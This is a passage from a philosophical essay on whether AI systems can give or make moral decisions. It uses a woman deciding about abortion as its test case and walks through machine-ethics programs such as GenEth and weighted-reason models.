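In the second case, Brian needs to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant recommends. In the third case, Charles's car is making a funny noise. He takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and does what the engineer suggests without further thought.

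Sparrow sees nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do. They would be foolish to ignore good advice, and if it turned out to be mistaken, they could tell themselves that they had chosen sensibly. But Adam's behaviour seems to Sparrow a caricature of moral reasoning, because Adam has hardly thought about the decision. If Adam later comes to believe that he did the wrong thing, having used the best app available will not comfort him.

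Sparrow explains that anyone could have done Brian's calculation for him, whereas a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. He does not mean that morality is a matter of opinion, since Adam would have nothing to struggle with if there were no right or wrong answer, and Adam cannot make his decision correct just by approving of it. But the way Adam thinks is part of what he can get right or wrong. If Brian adds up his payments while half asleep and gets the right total, nothing is wrong with the total. Gaita holds that shallow or sentimental thinking about a moral question, by contrast, is itself a way of being wrong, not just a cause of mistakes.

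The comparison is less damaging to machines than it looks, because Adam would seem just as shallow if he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists and accepted the majority's answer without further thought. The case is good evidence against thoughtless deference to anyone. The app also only predicts what experts would advise and makes no judgement itself. To show that no machine could do better, Sparrow needs his second claim, about what gives moral advice its weight.

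### Moral authority and remorse

Sparrow agrees that good people ask for advice, and that asking can show how seriously they take a decision. Some advice is factual, such as what Zack's life would be like if he survived. Some is theoretical, and a book can supply it just as well as a person. But the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice, and its force depends on who gives it. Gaita describes such a person as having something to say. The same words might be banal on a tea towel, or glib when spoken by someone who lacks that authority.

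The whole argument can be set out as follows:

1. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who cannot escape responsibility for it by following advice.
2. Moral advice has authority because of the adviser's life and character, and because the adviser stands behind it.
3. A decision is an agent's own, in the sense that matters here, only if it makes sense to suppose that the agent could feel remorse for it.
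4. Machines do not have lives that could show moral understanding, or faces and bodies that would let us tell real wisdom or remorse from an imitation.

Therefore machines cannot give advice with moral authority, and they cannot make moral decisions of their own.

You can regret bad weather, but you feel remorse only for a wrong you have done. Sparrow says that a machine could feel remorse only if it made sense to think that guilt could blight its life or that forgiveness could transform it. A printed apology, however long, would not settle the matter, because we could still doubt whether any feeling lay behind it. With other people, we normally see the sorrow in their faces and have no reason to doubt it.

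He similarly argues that nothing would distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. At most, a machine can offer ethical advice the way a book can.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is from "we could never tell" to "there is no difference". It relies on Wittgenstein's view that we see other people's feelings in their faces and behaviour rather than infer them from evidence. Someone who rejects that view can say that a machine might feel remorse even if nobody could ever be sure of it. Wisdom also seems to be partly recognisable in writing, since people have found good counsel in letters from strangers. Sparrow could reply that the reader imagines a life behind the letter and would feel cheated to learn that there was none. That is plausible when the letter offers consolation, but the quality of an argument does not depend on who gives it.

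### An adviser that knows you well

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) accepts that ethics is more than a fixed set of rules, but changes Adam's story. In the new version, an AI system called Hal has recorded and analysed so much of Adam's life that it can predict most of his choices. Adam agonises over his father and cannot decide, though time is running out. He considers flipping a coin but rejects the idea as flippant. He then realises that he knew his father best, and that Hal knows Adam best. He accepts Hal's help, knowing that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with the result.

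Gogoshin thinks we would not criticise this Adam, and that he remains as responsible as he would be if he had consulted a person. This seems right, but unlike the Adam in the old story, this one has thought hard before asking. Hal also answers the easier question of what Adam should do given his own values and his father's. Hal could answer that accurately even if Adam's values were terrible.

Gogoshin grants that this does not make Hal an ethical expert, because a good adviser should also point out considerations that Adam has missed. But an adviser may not need moral standing to do that. Gogoshin imagines reading a message on a tea towel, without knowing who put it there, and concluding after some thought that it deserves to be taken seriously. You can examine a neglected consideration for yourself, wherever it comes from. Sparrow's point about authority is stronger when an adviser asks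 you to take something on trust, such as "you will be able to live with this".

Gogoshin also argues that in everyday life, doing the right thing is a bigger problem than knowing what it is. People break promises through selfishness or weakness of will, and a machine might be better at following its own advice. This point is less relevant to abortion, where thoughtful people disagree about what is right.

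Gogoshin agrees that remorse matters in human beings. The prospect of guilt restrains us, and remorse afterwards helps us to reform. But this is how human morality works, and a machine might detect what matters morally and respond to it without feeling anything. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point to attempts to program a functional equivalent of guilt. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots, which are certain to make mistakes, should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Such a robot would have part of what remorse gives us, because it would change its conduct. But through remorse we also acknowledge the person we have wronged, and a robot does not do that merely by changing its conduct.

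Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks moral judgement depends on the ability to step back from your own motives and ask, of anything you want to do, whether it would be right. A system that only predicts human moral judgements, or only pursues a fixed reward, cannot ask this about its own goal. Sparks sees no reason to think a machine with this ability is impossible, though nobody yet knows how to describe the ability in terms an engineer could use. If Sparks is right, a machine could make moral judgements without a face or a life story.

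### Whether machines should have a moral role

Even if such machines are possible, building them may be a bad idea. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject six common reasons for building artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that reason about moral situations without human input at the time. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its results to a human operator, who decides what to do.

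They also doubt that anyone could show that machines reason about morality better than people do. We would need a standard of moral truth to show this, and if a machine discovered truths that everyone else had missed, we would have to take its superiority on faith. Handing over moral decisions might also weaken our own ability to make them. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

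Formosa and Ryan reply that some machines cannot avoid a moral role. A self-driving car might have a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill its passenger, and hitting a child. A human driver would act on instinct, and the car would have no time to ask anyone. A care robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her medicine every time, although she may have a right to refuse it. Formosa and Ryan add that people make moral decisions all the time without agreeing on a moral theory, so disagreement is no reason to keep machines from making them.

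These examples do little to support letting a machine decide about a pregnancy. A woman considering an abortion usually has at least a few days, and she is there to make the decision herself. Formosa and Ryan say that when time is not urgent, we will not want to hand over many moral choices, and they suggest that machines could advise us as we deliberate. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not object to a system like Corti that informs a human decision. Neither side gives a reason for letting a machine decide in Beth's place, though they could still disagree about whether it should offer her moral views or only facts.

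*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) argues that there are deeper reasons to reject artificial moral agents. A machine chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set, whereas a moral agent also chooses the goal. Sison and Redín add that machines work in narrow domains such as chess, while moral agency covers the whole of life. Language models have since weakened this second point, because people now consult them about almost anything. The first point is harder to answer, since a model can discuss someone's goals without having goals of its own.

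### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons that they think would hold however good the technology became. The first, like Lindemann's point about exceptions, is that no list of instructions can capture moral judgement. One reply, from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), is that a machine-learning system can infer its own principles from examples. This reply is much stronger now, because language models discuss moral problems fluently even though nobody wrote rules for them to follow in doing so. What they have learned may still fall short of judgement.

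The second objection is that an autonomous weapon would not act for the right reasons even if it always chose the right target. Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain ethnicity but kills only legitimate targets. We would still object to sending him to war. A machine does not share his hatred, but it does not have a good soldier's reasons either. Purves and colleagues count this as a serious reason against using autonomous weapons, though one that other reasons could outweigh.

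Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so only 5% of the time. People at risk of being hit by mistake would have good reason to prefer the machine. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons, and that a machine incapable of acting for bad ones may be preferable. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) also rejects the argument that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

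If a program only gives advice, Beth is the one who acts, so the question is whether she does so for the right reasons. If she ends or continues her pregnancy only because a program recommended it, she may do the right thing without knowing what makes it right. Hursthouse, who judges acts by the character they express, could criticize this even if the recommendation was correct. But if the program's advice includes something Beth had overlooked, and she decides after thinking it over that it matters, she acts on a reason of her own.

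### Beth's question

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that advises a person facing a moral choice and leaves the choice to her. Suppose Beth asks one whether it would be wrong to end her pregnancy. Its answer can be correct. Sparrow himself thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and the truth of an answer does not depend on who gives it. A program that answers "yes" is correct if Lee and George are right that an embryo has full moral status, even though the program has never loved or lost anyone, and "no" is correct if Warren is right that only persons have full moral rights. For Hursthouse the answer would depend on Beth's motives, and for Chambers partly on her own commitment.

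It is harder for Beth than for Brian to know that the answer is correct. Brian can check his mortgage app against another calculator or do the sums by hand. Beth has no agreed list of answers to test a moral advisor against, because the people who might write one disagree about abortion.

A woman deciding whether to have an abortion has reason not to defer to an AI system's moral verdict. She can rely on good medical sources for how far along she is and what the risks are, since doctors can test such claims. Moral verdicts have no comparable record of success. Even if the system were reliable, a verdict without reasons would not tell her why it was true. She could not explain her decision to her partner, or work out whether the verdict still held after her circumstances changed. She would have the same problem with a verdict without reasons from a priest or a philosopher.

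Still, giving weight to someone else's judgement is not always shallow. If Beth knows that she is exhausted or that her partner is pressuring her, she may be wise to rely more than usual on a person she trusts. She is asking because the answer is not plain to her, so it will not help her much to be told that it is. Some opponents of abortion will nevertheless say that the answer is plain and that she should accept it from any source, just as someone tempted to steal should accept the word "don't" even if it is printed on a tea towel. Some defenders will say the same to a woman who feels guilty about an early abortion that they consider plainly permissible.

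If ending the pregnancy and continuing it are both permissible, Beth still has to choose. A system like Hal might help by reminding her what she has cared about in the past. But if Hal predicted that she would continue the pregnancy, the prediction would not be a reason to do so. A friend who once faced the same choice could tell her what it was like to live with the decision, which is the kind of advice Sparrow values most.

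Supporters of artificial moral advisors mostly want them to assist human judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that people often fall short of their own principles, partly because intuition and emotion mislead them, and that an AI system could help them make better-informed decisions. *AI Moral Enhancement* favours systems that improve the user's own skill at judging. Such a system might explain to Beth both Thomson's argument and Lee and George's, then ask which premises she rejects.

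*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue. The advice still influenced users' judgements more than they realised. The contradictions came from an early model, but the finding about users may well apply to newer ones. If so, Beth could defer to an advisor while believing that she had made up her own mind.

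Sparrow and Gogoshin agree that the person who makes the decision is responsible for it, so Beth could not excuse herself by saying that the app decided. But others may share the responsibility. If the app gave her false information about a medical risk, she would be less to blame for a choice that depended on it, and the developers might be to blame instead. The same would be true if a company secretly designed its app to steer women towards one answer. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of an AI system to the owner of a dog, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

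Most of these writers would not hold the program responsible, though *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the general view that robots cannot be responsible in the way adult humans are. Beth's responsibility for the decision is no reason for her to make it without help, since a judge is responsible for her ruling even if a clerk drafted it.

### Keeping the decision in human hands

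*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) lists five grounds on which people can challenge a machine's moral decision. The decision may violate an ethical principle, depend on false or missing information, come without an explanation, or turn out badly in practice. The fifth ground is that the system does not let people give feedback, intervene or override it. Aijaz considers this the most important, and holds that a human's decision must take precedence over the machine's.

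Beth could use some of these grounds, for example by pointing out that the program had the wrong date for her pregnancy or gave no explanation. The ethical ground would be less useful, because Aijaz allows a challenge based on any valid ethical theory, and either verdict on abortion conflicts with a theory that serious philosophers defend. Aijaz also observes that a problem affecting individuals becomes easier to contest once it affects a community. But because the advice is private, Beth might never learn that thousands of other women had received the same bad answer.

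Pope Leo XIV has also called for human control. In a message to a UN summit in July 2025, he said that AI cannot replicate moral discernment or the ability to form genuine relationships (TRT Global, *Папата повика на глобално управување со ВИ*). His encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls for the strictest ethical limits on AI in war (Lamb, 2026, *Pope Leo warns of AI fueling warfare in first major theological document*).

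On 30 October 2026, Leo spoke to AI experts at the Vatican. TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he called machines tools, not persons, and said that AI has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, and does not mature through relationships. He said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force need effective and responsible human oversight. He also recalled that Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever decide to take a human life. Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) reports that Leo argued strongly for worldwide regulation and against autonomous weapons.

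Leo's reasons resemble Sparrow's, since both appeal to the experience and relationships that machines lack. But the Catholic Church also teaches that deliberate abortion is always gravely wrong, so in its view a human being must make the decision and only one decision is right. Leo's examples concerned military target lists and border-control databases, where officials make decisions about other people. For anyone who believes that a fetus is a human being with full moral status, Francis's rule would also forbid leaving a decision about abortion to a machine. Someone who rejects that belief can reach the same conclusion because the decision concerns the woman's own body and future. Either could accept Beth asking a machine for advice, but human oversight would mean very little if she followed every recommendation, as Adam did.

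## Programs that weigh reasons

Even if Beth should make the decision herself, a program might help her by setting out the reasons on each side and showing what follows from them. Researchers in machine ethics have built such programs since the mid-2000s, mostly for problems much easier than abortion.

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) sorts such programs by how they acquire moral information. In a top-down design, programmers write the rules. Anyone can read them, but the programmers have to foresee every possible exception. In a bottom-up design, the system learns from examples. Delphi, for instance, is a neural network trained on moral examples in ordinary language. Bottom-up designs save programmers from writing rules, but make it hard to tell what the system has learned. In a hybrid design, people decide how to describe a moral problem,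 and the machine learns from examples how the parts of the description combine.

### Duties as numbers

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built the best-known hybrid systems. They started from W. D. Ross's theory that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, any of which can give way to another. Ross relied on intuition to tell which duty should give way in each case. The Andersons wanted a program to work out a rule for this from cases on which ethicists already agree.

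*How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) describes a patient who refuses an antibiotic because his religious beliefs forbid medication. The drug would probably prevent some mild complications, and his doctor can either accept the refusal or try to change his mind. Each option gets a score for three duties, which are respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm and doing him good. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for preventing harm and −1 for doing good. Trying to change his mind scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the other two.

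If the doctor added up these numbers, accepting would get 0 and trying again would get 1. But Anderson and Anderson report that medical ethicists would say she should accept the refusal, so the program needs a better method than addition. Dilemmas of this type have 18 possible combinations of scores. The program learned a rule from the right answers to four of them, and the rule gave the right answers to the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would also either lead to some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this rule before.

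### How GenEth learns a principle

The medical program had three fixed duties. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) lets an ethicist add duties as new cases require them.

The ethicist enters a choice between two acts, names the features that matter morally, and gives each act a whole number for each feature. GenEth infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature and represents each act as a list of integers, positive where the act satisfies a duty and negative where it violates one. The ethicist also enters which act is preferable. GenEth subtracts the worse act's numbers from the better act's to get a positive case, which must satisfy the finished principle. Reversing the subtraction gives a negative case, which must not satisfy it.

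The Andersons use the example of a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, and the driver should keep control. In the second, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over.

| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
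| Case 1: driver keeps control (preferable) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1: car takes control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Case 1: difference** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: car takes control (preferable) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: driver keeps control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 2: difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

A principle in GenEth consists of lower bounds on these differences. One act counts as preferable to another if every difference reaches its bound. GenEth starts with bounds low enough to accept every comparison, then raises them until they exclude all the negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds an alternative set of bounds and raises those until they accept the missing case but no negative one. This kind of learning is called inductive logic programming, in which a program infers logical rules from approved and rejected examples.

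For the first case alone, the bounds start at (−2, −2, −2), the lowest possible differences. The positive case (0, 0, 2) and the negative case (0, 0, −2) both meet these bounds. Raising the third bound to −1 excludes the negative case, so GenEth stops there. Its first principle is that an act is preferable if it scores no more than one point lower than the alternative on respect for the driver's autonomy.

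The second case conflicts with that principle, because the positive case (0, 2, −2) fails the bound on autonomy while the negative case (0, −2, 2) passes. GenEth therefore starts again at the lowest bounds and raises them to (−2, −1, −1). These exclude both negative cases but also the second positive case, so GenEth adds a second set of bounds, (−2, 1, −2). The bound on staying in lane has to rise to 1 in this set because 0 would still admit the first negative case.

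An act is now preferable if it is at most one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is better on lane-keeping. Both positive cases meet this condition and neither negative case does. Anderson and Anderson preferred rules like this to numerical weights partly because they had already proved that a fixed weight for each duty cannot capture how duties interact. Users can also get an explanation from the rules by tracing the car's decision to a clause of the principle, and that clause to the cases behind it.

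After four more cases, which add duties about speeding and harm to people, the principle has five alternative clauses. It can still go badly wrong in situations the cases do not cover. Under one clause, an act is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing harm. Suppose the driver is about to hit a pedestrian and the car could swerve into an empty lane. Taking control is preferable under the harm clause, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under the lane clause. GenEth ranks two acts as equal when each is preferable to the other, so it would rank hitting the pedestrian equal to missing her.

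The Andersons acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases is incomplete, and an ethicist could correct this mistake by adding the pedestrian example as a seventh case. But she would first have to notice the mistake, which she could do only by judging for herself that the car should swerve.

### Testing GenEth against ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and compared the answers with the program's. The questions covered reminders to take medicine, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on each question.

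One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. But 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the program, so the overall figure is weaker evidence about new cases than it seems. The most contested questions were about refusing treatment, the topic closest to abortion, since both involve what a patient may decide about her own body.

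Passing such a test shows that a program's answers match those of its judges. If ethicists who accept Lee and George's argument supplied both the training cases and the test answers, a program could pass while classifying abortion as wrong from conception. Ethicists who accept Warren's argument could produce a program that passed with the opposite verdict, and each program's principle could fit its own cases perfectly.

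The Andersons also used their method to control robots. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype that runs on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and reminds people to take their medicine. A human overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur. The scores for each possible act change as time passes, and the robot always chooses the act that its principle ranks highest. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the system on a simulated and a real robot in eldercare.

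### Reasons and the facts that change their weight

GenEth treats every morally relevant feature in the same way, but some facts matter only because they affect how strong a reason is. If a friend releases you from a promise, she removes your reason to keep it without giving you a reason to break it.

Alcaraz and colleagues built a system that represents such facts separately. Each reason has a default weight. An amplifier increases that weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter removes it. They draw these in a diagram called a normative graph, with arrows from each fact to the act or reason it affects.

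The simplest of their four formulas for the final weight of a reason is additive:

final weight = *u* × max(0, *w* + *A* − *B*)

Here *w* is the default weight, *A* is the total weight of the reason's amplifiers, and *B* is that of its attenuators. The number *u* is 0 if an undercutter applies and 1 if none does, and the maximum prevents a weight from falling below zero. To score an act, the program adds the final weights of the reasons for it and subtracts those of the reasons against it. If one act has the highest score, it is required and the others are forbidden. If several acts share the highest score, they are all permissible.

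In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake yesterday and made you promise to eat it. You are now on a video call with her, and your hungry niece is sitting beside you. Your niece stole a toy from another child earlier today but sincerely regrets it. When your mother sees how hungry she looks, she releases you from your promise. You can either eat the cake or give it to your niece.

| Fact | Role | Default weight | Final weight |
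|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | Reason to eat it | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason to eat it | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason to give it to her | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Reason to give it to her | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Reason against giving it to her | 3 | 1 |
| She regrets the theft | Attenuator of the reason about the toy | 2 | 2 |
| Your mother released you | Undercutter of the promise | 3 | 3 |

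Eating the cake scores 0 + 2 = 2. Giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you are required to give it to your niece.

Small changes to the story change the verdict. If your mother had not released you, the promise would keep its weight of 2, both acts would score 4, and either would be permissible. If your niece also felt no regret, giving her the cake would score only 2, and you would be required to eat it in front of her. An act is optional in this system only when the scores tie, which seems the wrong explanation of why you may keep your kidney or give it to a stranger.

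### How the program estimates the weights

Alcaraz and colleagues chose the weights in the cake example themselves. For larger problems, they estimate weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection.

The algorithm starts with ten candidate lists, each containing a weight between 0 and 5 for every consideration. It scores each list by the number of training cases in which its weights produce the right set of permissible acts, and it is more likely to keep lists with high scores. It also makes new lists by joining the first part of one list to the second part of another, and occasionally replaces a weight with a random number. After 100 rounds, it reports the best list it has found.

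With 200 training cases and 50 considerations, the estimated weights gave the right answer in about 90% of 300 new cases, and with 100 considerations accuracy stayed above 80%. But none of these cases described a real moral problem. The researchers had a computer generate a random graph with random weights, used a formula to calculate which acts were permissible, and then hid the weights. The "right" answers were the ones those invented weights implied. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover hidden weights well enough to predict their verdicts, but not whether any set of weights captures what is right.

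The algorithm also received the structure of each case in advance, including which facts were reasons, which acts they favoured and which facts modified those reasons. This structure helped a great deal. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, the program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula. Learning the weights added another 22 to 28 percentage points. They suggest that experts, such as professional ethicists, could supply the structure for real cases, and they say the system is not ready for real use. Much of the disagreement about abortion concerns that structure, so the experts would have to settle it before the program could start learning.

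### Newer systems

Some later designs avoid numerical weights. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, where the robot could knock them into the river, and others may already be drowning. At first, the robot may ignore someone in the water because it has not learned that a drowning person gives it a reason to act. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells the robot that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that reason to its list.

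The robot also learns which duty comes first when two conflict, for example when it cannot rescue a swimmer without pushing someone off the bridge. A ranking is easier to learn than exact weights, but Alcaraz and colleagues object that an earlier theory of this type has no natural way to combine several weaker reasons against a stronger one. The robot's priorities also depend entirely on its judge. In Dargasz's experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the robot was learning answers that someone had already written down.

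*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) keeps the numbers but attaches them to facts rather than moral principles. In its example, a care robot must decide whether to give medicine to a patient who refuses it. The risk to the patient's health has a weight of 7, and the strength of the refusal a weight of 9. The program treats each principle as an assumption that the user can accept or drop. The robot gives the medicine if the user accepts only the principle of doing good, and withholds it if the user accepts only respect for autonomy. The user can also keep both principles and tolerate the conflict, with a penalty of 7.

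Since 9 is greater than 7, the program slightly favours withholding the medicine, but a person can override it. Baldi and colleagues want the system to disentangle moral conflicts and leave people to resolve them. This makes it a better model for an adviser than a system that only gives a verdict. But comparing 7 with 9 makes sense only if a point of medical risk matters as much as a point of reluctance. The programmer has in effect given the two principles equal weight without saying so.

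Knoks, one of the designers of the normative graphs, has since turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a single reward fits poorly with the idea that there are different kinds of reasons. For example, smoking a cigarette is good for you in that you enjoy it and bad for you in that it damages your health. A single reward combines these into one number, so a system trained on it could not use it to explain what counted for and against the act.

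Language models may be able to supply some of what earlier programs needed from experts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that 11 models identified in 100 moral cases with those that people identified. The models found most of the considerations on the human lists but missed 2,542, and they added 5,748 that the human lists lacked. One of the models, GPT-5.4, helped decide what each list was missing, and the counts do not show how many of the additions were important. Even so, a model could probably give Beth a fuller list of things to think about than a programmer could prepare in advance, though she would still have to decide which of them were good reasons.

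### What a machine should do when ethicists disagree

The Andersons anticipated the worry that their method depends on agreement among ethicists, and in 2009 they gave abortion as an example of an unresolved issue. Their answer, which they repeated when they presented GenEth, is that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right, but that the program can show whether the ethicists recognise different features, see the same features as present to different degrees, or give them different relative weights. GenEth has no explicit weights, so a disagreement about weights would appear as a difference in the lower bounds.

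Beth loses very little under the rule against deciding, because a program can still explain the arguments to her. The rule would be harder to apply to a machine that had to act immediately, like Formosa and Ryan's self-driving car. Anderson and Anderson expect this problem to be uncommon, because they think we are more likely to agree about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another.

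The rule also does not help when the experts agree and are wrong. The Andersons point out that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, although they once did not. In a society whose experts approved of slavery, the rule would have allowed a machine to help enforce it. Some people on each side of the abortion debate think their opponents are plainly mistaken, so they might deny that the disagreement is genuine in the sense the rule requires. GenEth could not settle whether they were right.

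### Locating the disagreement about abortion

Philosophers entering a description of Beth's pregnancy into GenEth would disagree about which features to include. Lee and George would include the feature that ending the pregnancy kills a being with full moral status. Warren would say that no such feature is present. Chambers would want a feature for whether Beth had committed herself to having a child. Knoks and Slavkovik make the same point about moral theories, which mostly share the idea of reasons for and against an act but disagree about which facts are reasons.

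Marquis and McMahan come closer to disagreeing about degree. Both count the loss of a good future against killing, but McMahan discounts that loss when the victim has little psychological connection to its later self. A normative graph would represent the weak connection as an attenuator, which Marquis would remove. The dispute is therefore about structure in the graph but about degree in the other program, so how it is classified depends partly on how the programmer describes the problem.

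Two doctors might both accept Marquis's reason against abortion and agree about the danger that a pregnancy poses to a patient, yet weigh the two differently. One might think that only a threat to her life could justify ending the pregnancy, while the other thinks that the risk of a serious permanent injury is enough. GenEth could show them that this is all they disagree about, which might save them from arguing about the status of the fetus, but it could not determine who was right.

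GenEth may be more useful for checking one person's views than for comparing those of several people. If an ethicist gives different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction, and she has to add a feature, change a score or withdraw a verdict. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong because of what the fetus is, but permissible after rape, would have to say what makes the difference, since the fetus is the same kind of being in both cases. Someone who permits abortion shortly before birth but condemns killing a newborn would have to answer a similar question. Thomson's point that the fetus needs the woman's body might help either of them. But GenEth would also accept an arbitrary difference, such as the day of the week, so the user still has to judge whether the difference matters.

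The system that Alcaraz and colleagues built would be less helpful here because it tolerates inconsistent data. Its accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher even when each training case had a 40% chance of having its right answer replaced with a random one. This is an advantage when the errors are random. But if half the ethicists labelled abortion wrong and half permissible, the algorithm would look for weights that matched as many labels as possible and then give a single verdict, with no sign that the ethicists had disagreed.

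Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish asking why an act is right from asking why some fact is a reason for it, and a program can answer the first question better than the second. If Beth asked why a program had called abortion wrong, the program could answer that the fetus would lose a valuable future. If she asked why that loss counts so heavily against abortion, she would need Marquis's argument, because the weight in the program would only record that someone had accepted that argument.

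Thomson's view is the hardest to fit into either system. A normative graph can represent part of it. The fact that the violinist has no right to your kidneys would be an undercutter, removing the reason that unplugging him violates his right to life. But he still needs you to survive, and Thomson agrees that his need matters. If the program compares his life with nine months of yours, his life will presumably weigh more, and the program will report that you are required to stay.

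A programmer could avoid this result by giving his need a very low weight, but Thomson does not think his need is slight. GenEth does not add up weights. It only ranks acts, however, so it cannot report that leaving is permissible even though staying would be better. Thomson could agree with her opponents about every feature, degree and weight and still reject their conclusion, because she denies that the act with the weightier reasons is always required.

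## Formal limits on adding up reasons

Suppose a program gives a woman's reasons for ending her pregnancy a total weight of 7, and gives the reason against ending it a weight of *w*, a number people would disagree about. If *w* is 6, the program reports that she is required to end the pregnancy. If *w* is 8, it reports that ending it is forbidden. The program permits either choice only if *w* is exactly 7.

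Defenders of abortion usually think that a woman may either end an early pregnancy or continue it, and hardly any think she must end it. A program with a single scale, like the one Alcaraz and colleagues built, can represent this view only as an exact tie, which the slightest change would break. If the reasons on each side total 7 and a rent increase raises the total for abortion to 7.001, the program's output is that she must end the pregnancy. Opponents of abortion face the same problem with adoption, since most of them think that a woman who gives birth may either raise the child or place it for adoption, and the reasons for those two options surely do not balance exactly every time.

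A programmer could try giving every act a head start. *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons* (Tucker, 2020) describes a rule on which an act is permissible unless the reasons against it are heavier by at least 5. Ending the pregnancy is then permissible if *w* is below 12, and continuing it is permissible if *w* is above 2, so abortion is optional over a wide range. But every other act gets the same head start. Suppose you promised to return a book today, which has a weight of 3, and would rather watch television, which has a weight of 1. The rule permits you to watch television. Cutting the head start to 2 would require you to return the book, but abortion is then optional only if *w* is between 5 and 9.

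### Two kinds of weight

The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested that a reason has two strengths. Its justifying weight is how strongly it counts towards making an act permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it counts towards making the alternatives wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* illustrates this with a child in a burning building whom you could save only by suffering severe burns. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. You may stay outside, because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) is greater than the requiring weight of saving the child (100). You may also go in, because the justifying weight of saving the child (100) is greater than the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (5).

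Tucker turns this idea into a model with two scales. An act is permissible if the justifying weight of the reasons for it is at least as great as the requiring weight of the reasons for the alternative. The act is required if it is permissible and the alternative is not.

Suppose the woman's reasons for ending her pregnancy have a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 2, and the reason for continuing it has a justifying weight and a requiring weight of *w*. Ending the pregnancy is permissible if *w* is no more than 7, and continuing it is permissible if *w* is at least 2.

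| *w* | Ending the pregnancy, on one scale | Ending the pregnancy, on two scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Required | Required |
| 5 | Required | Optional |
| 7 | Optional | Optional |
| 9 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

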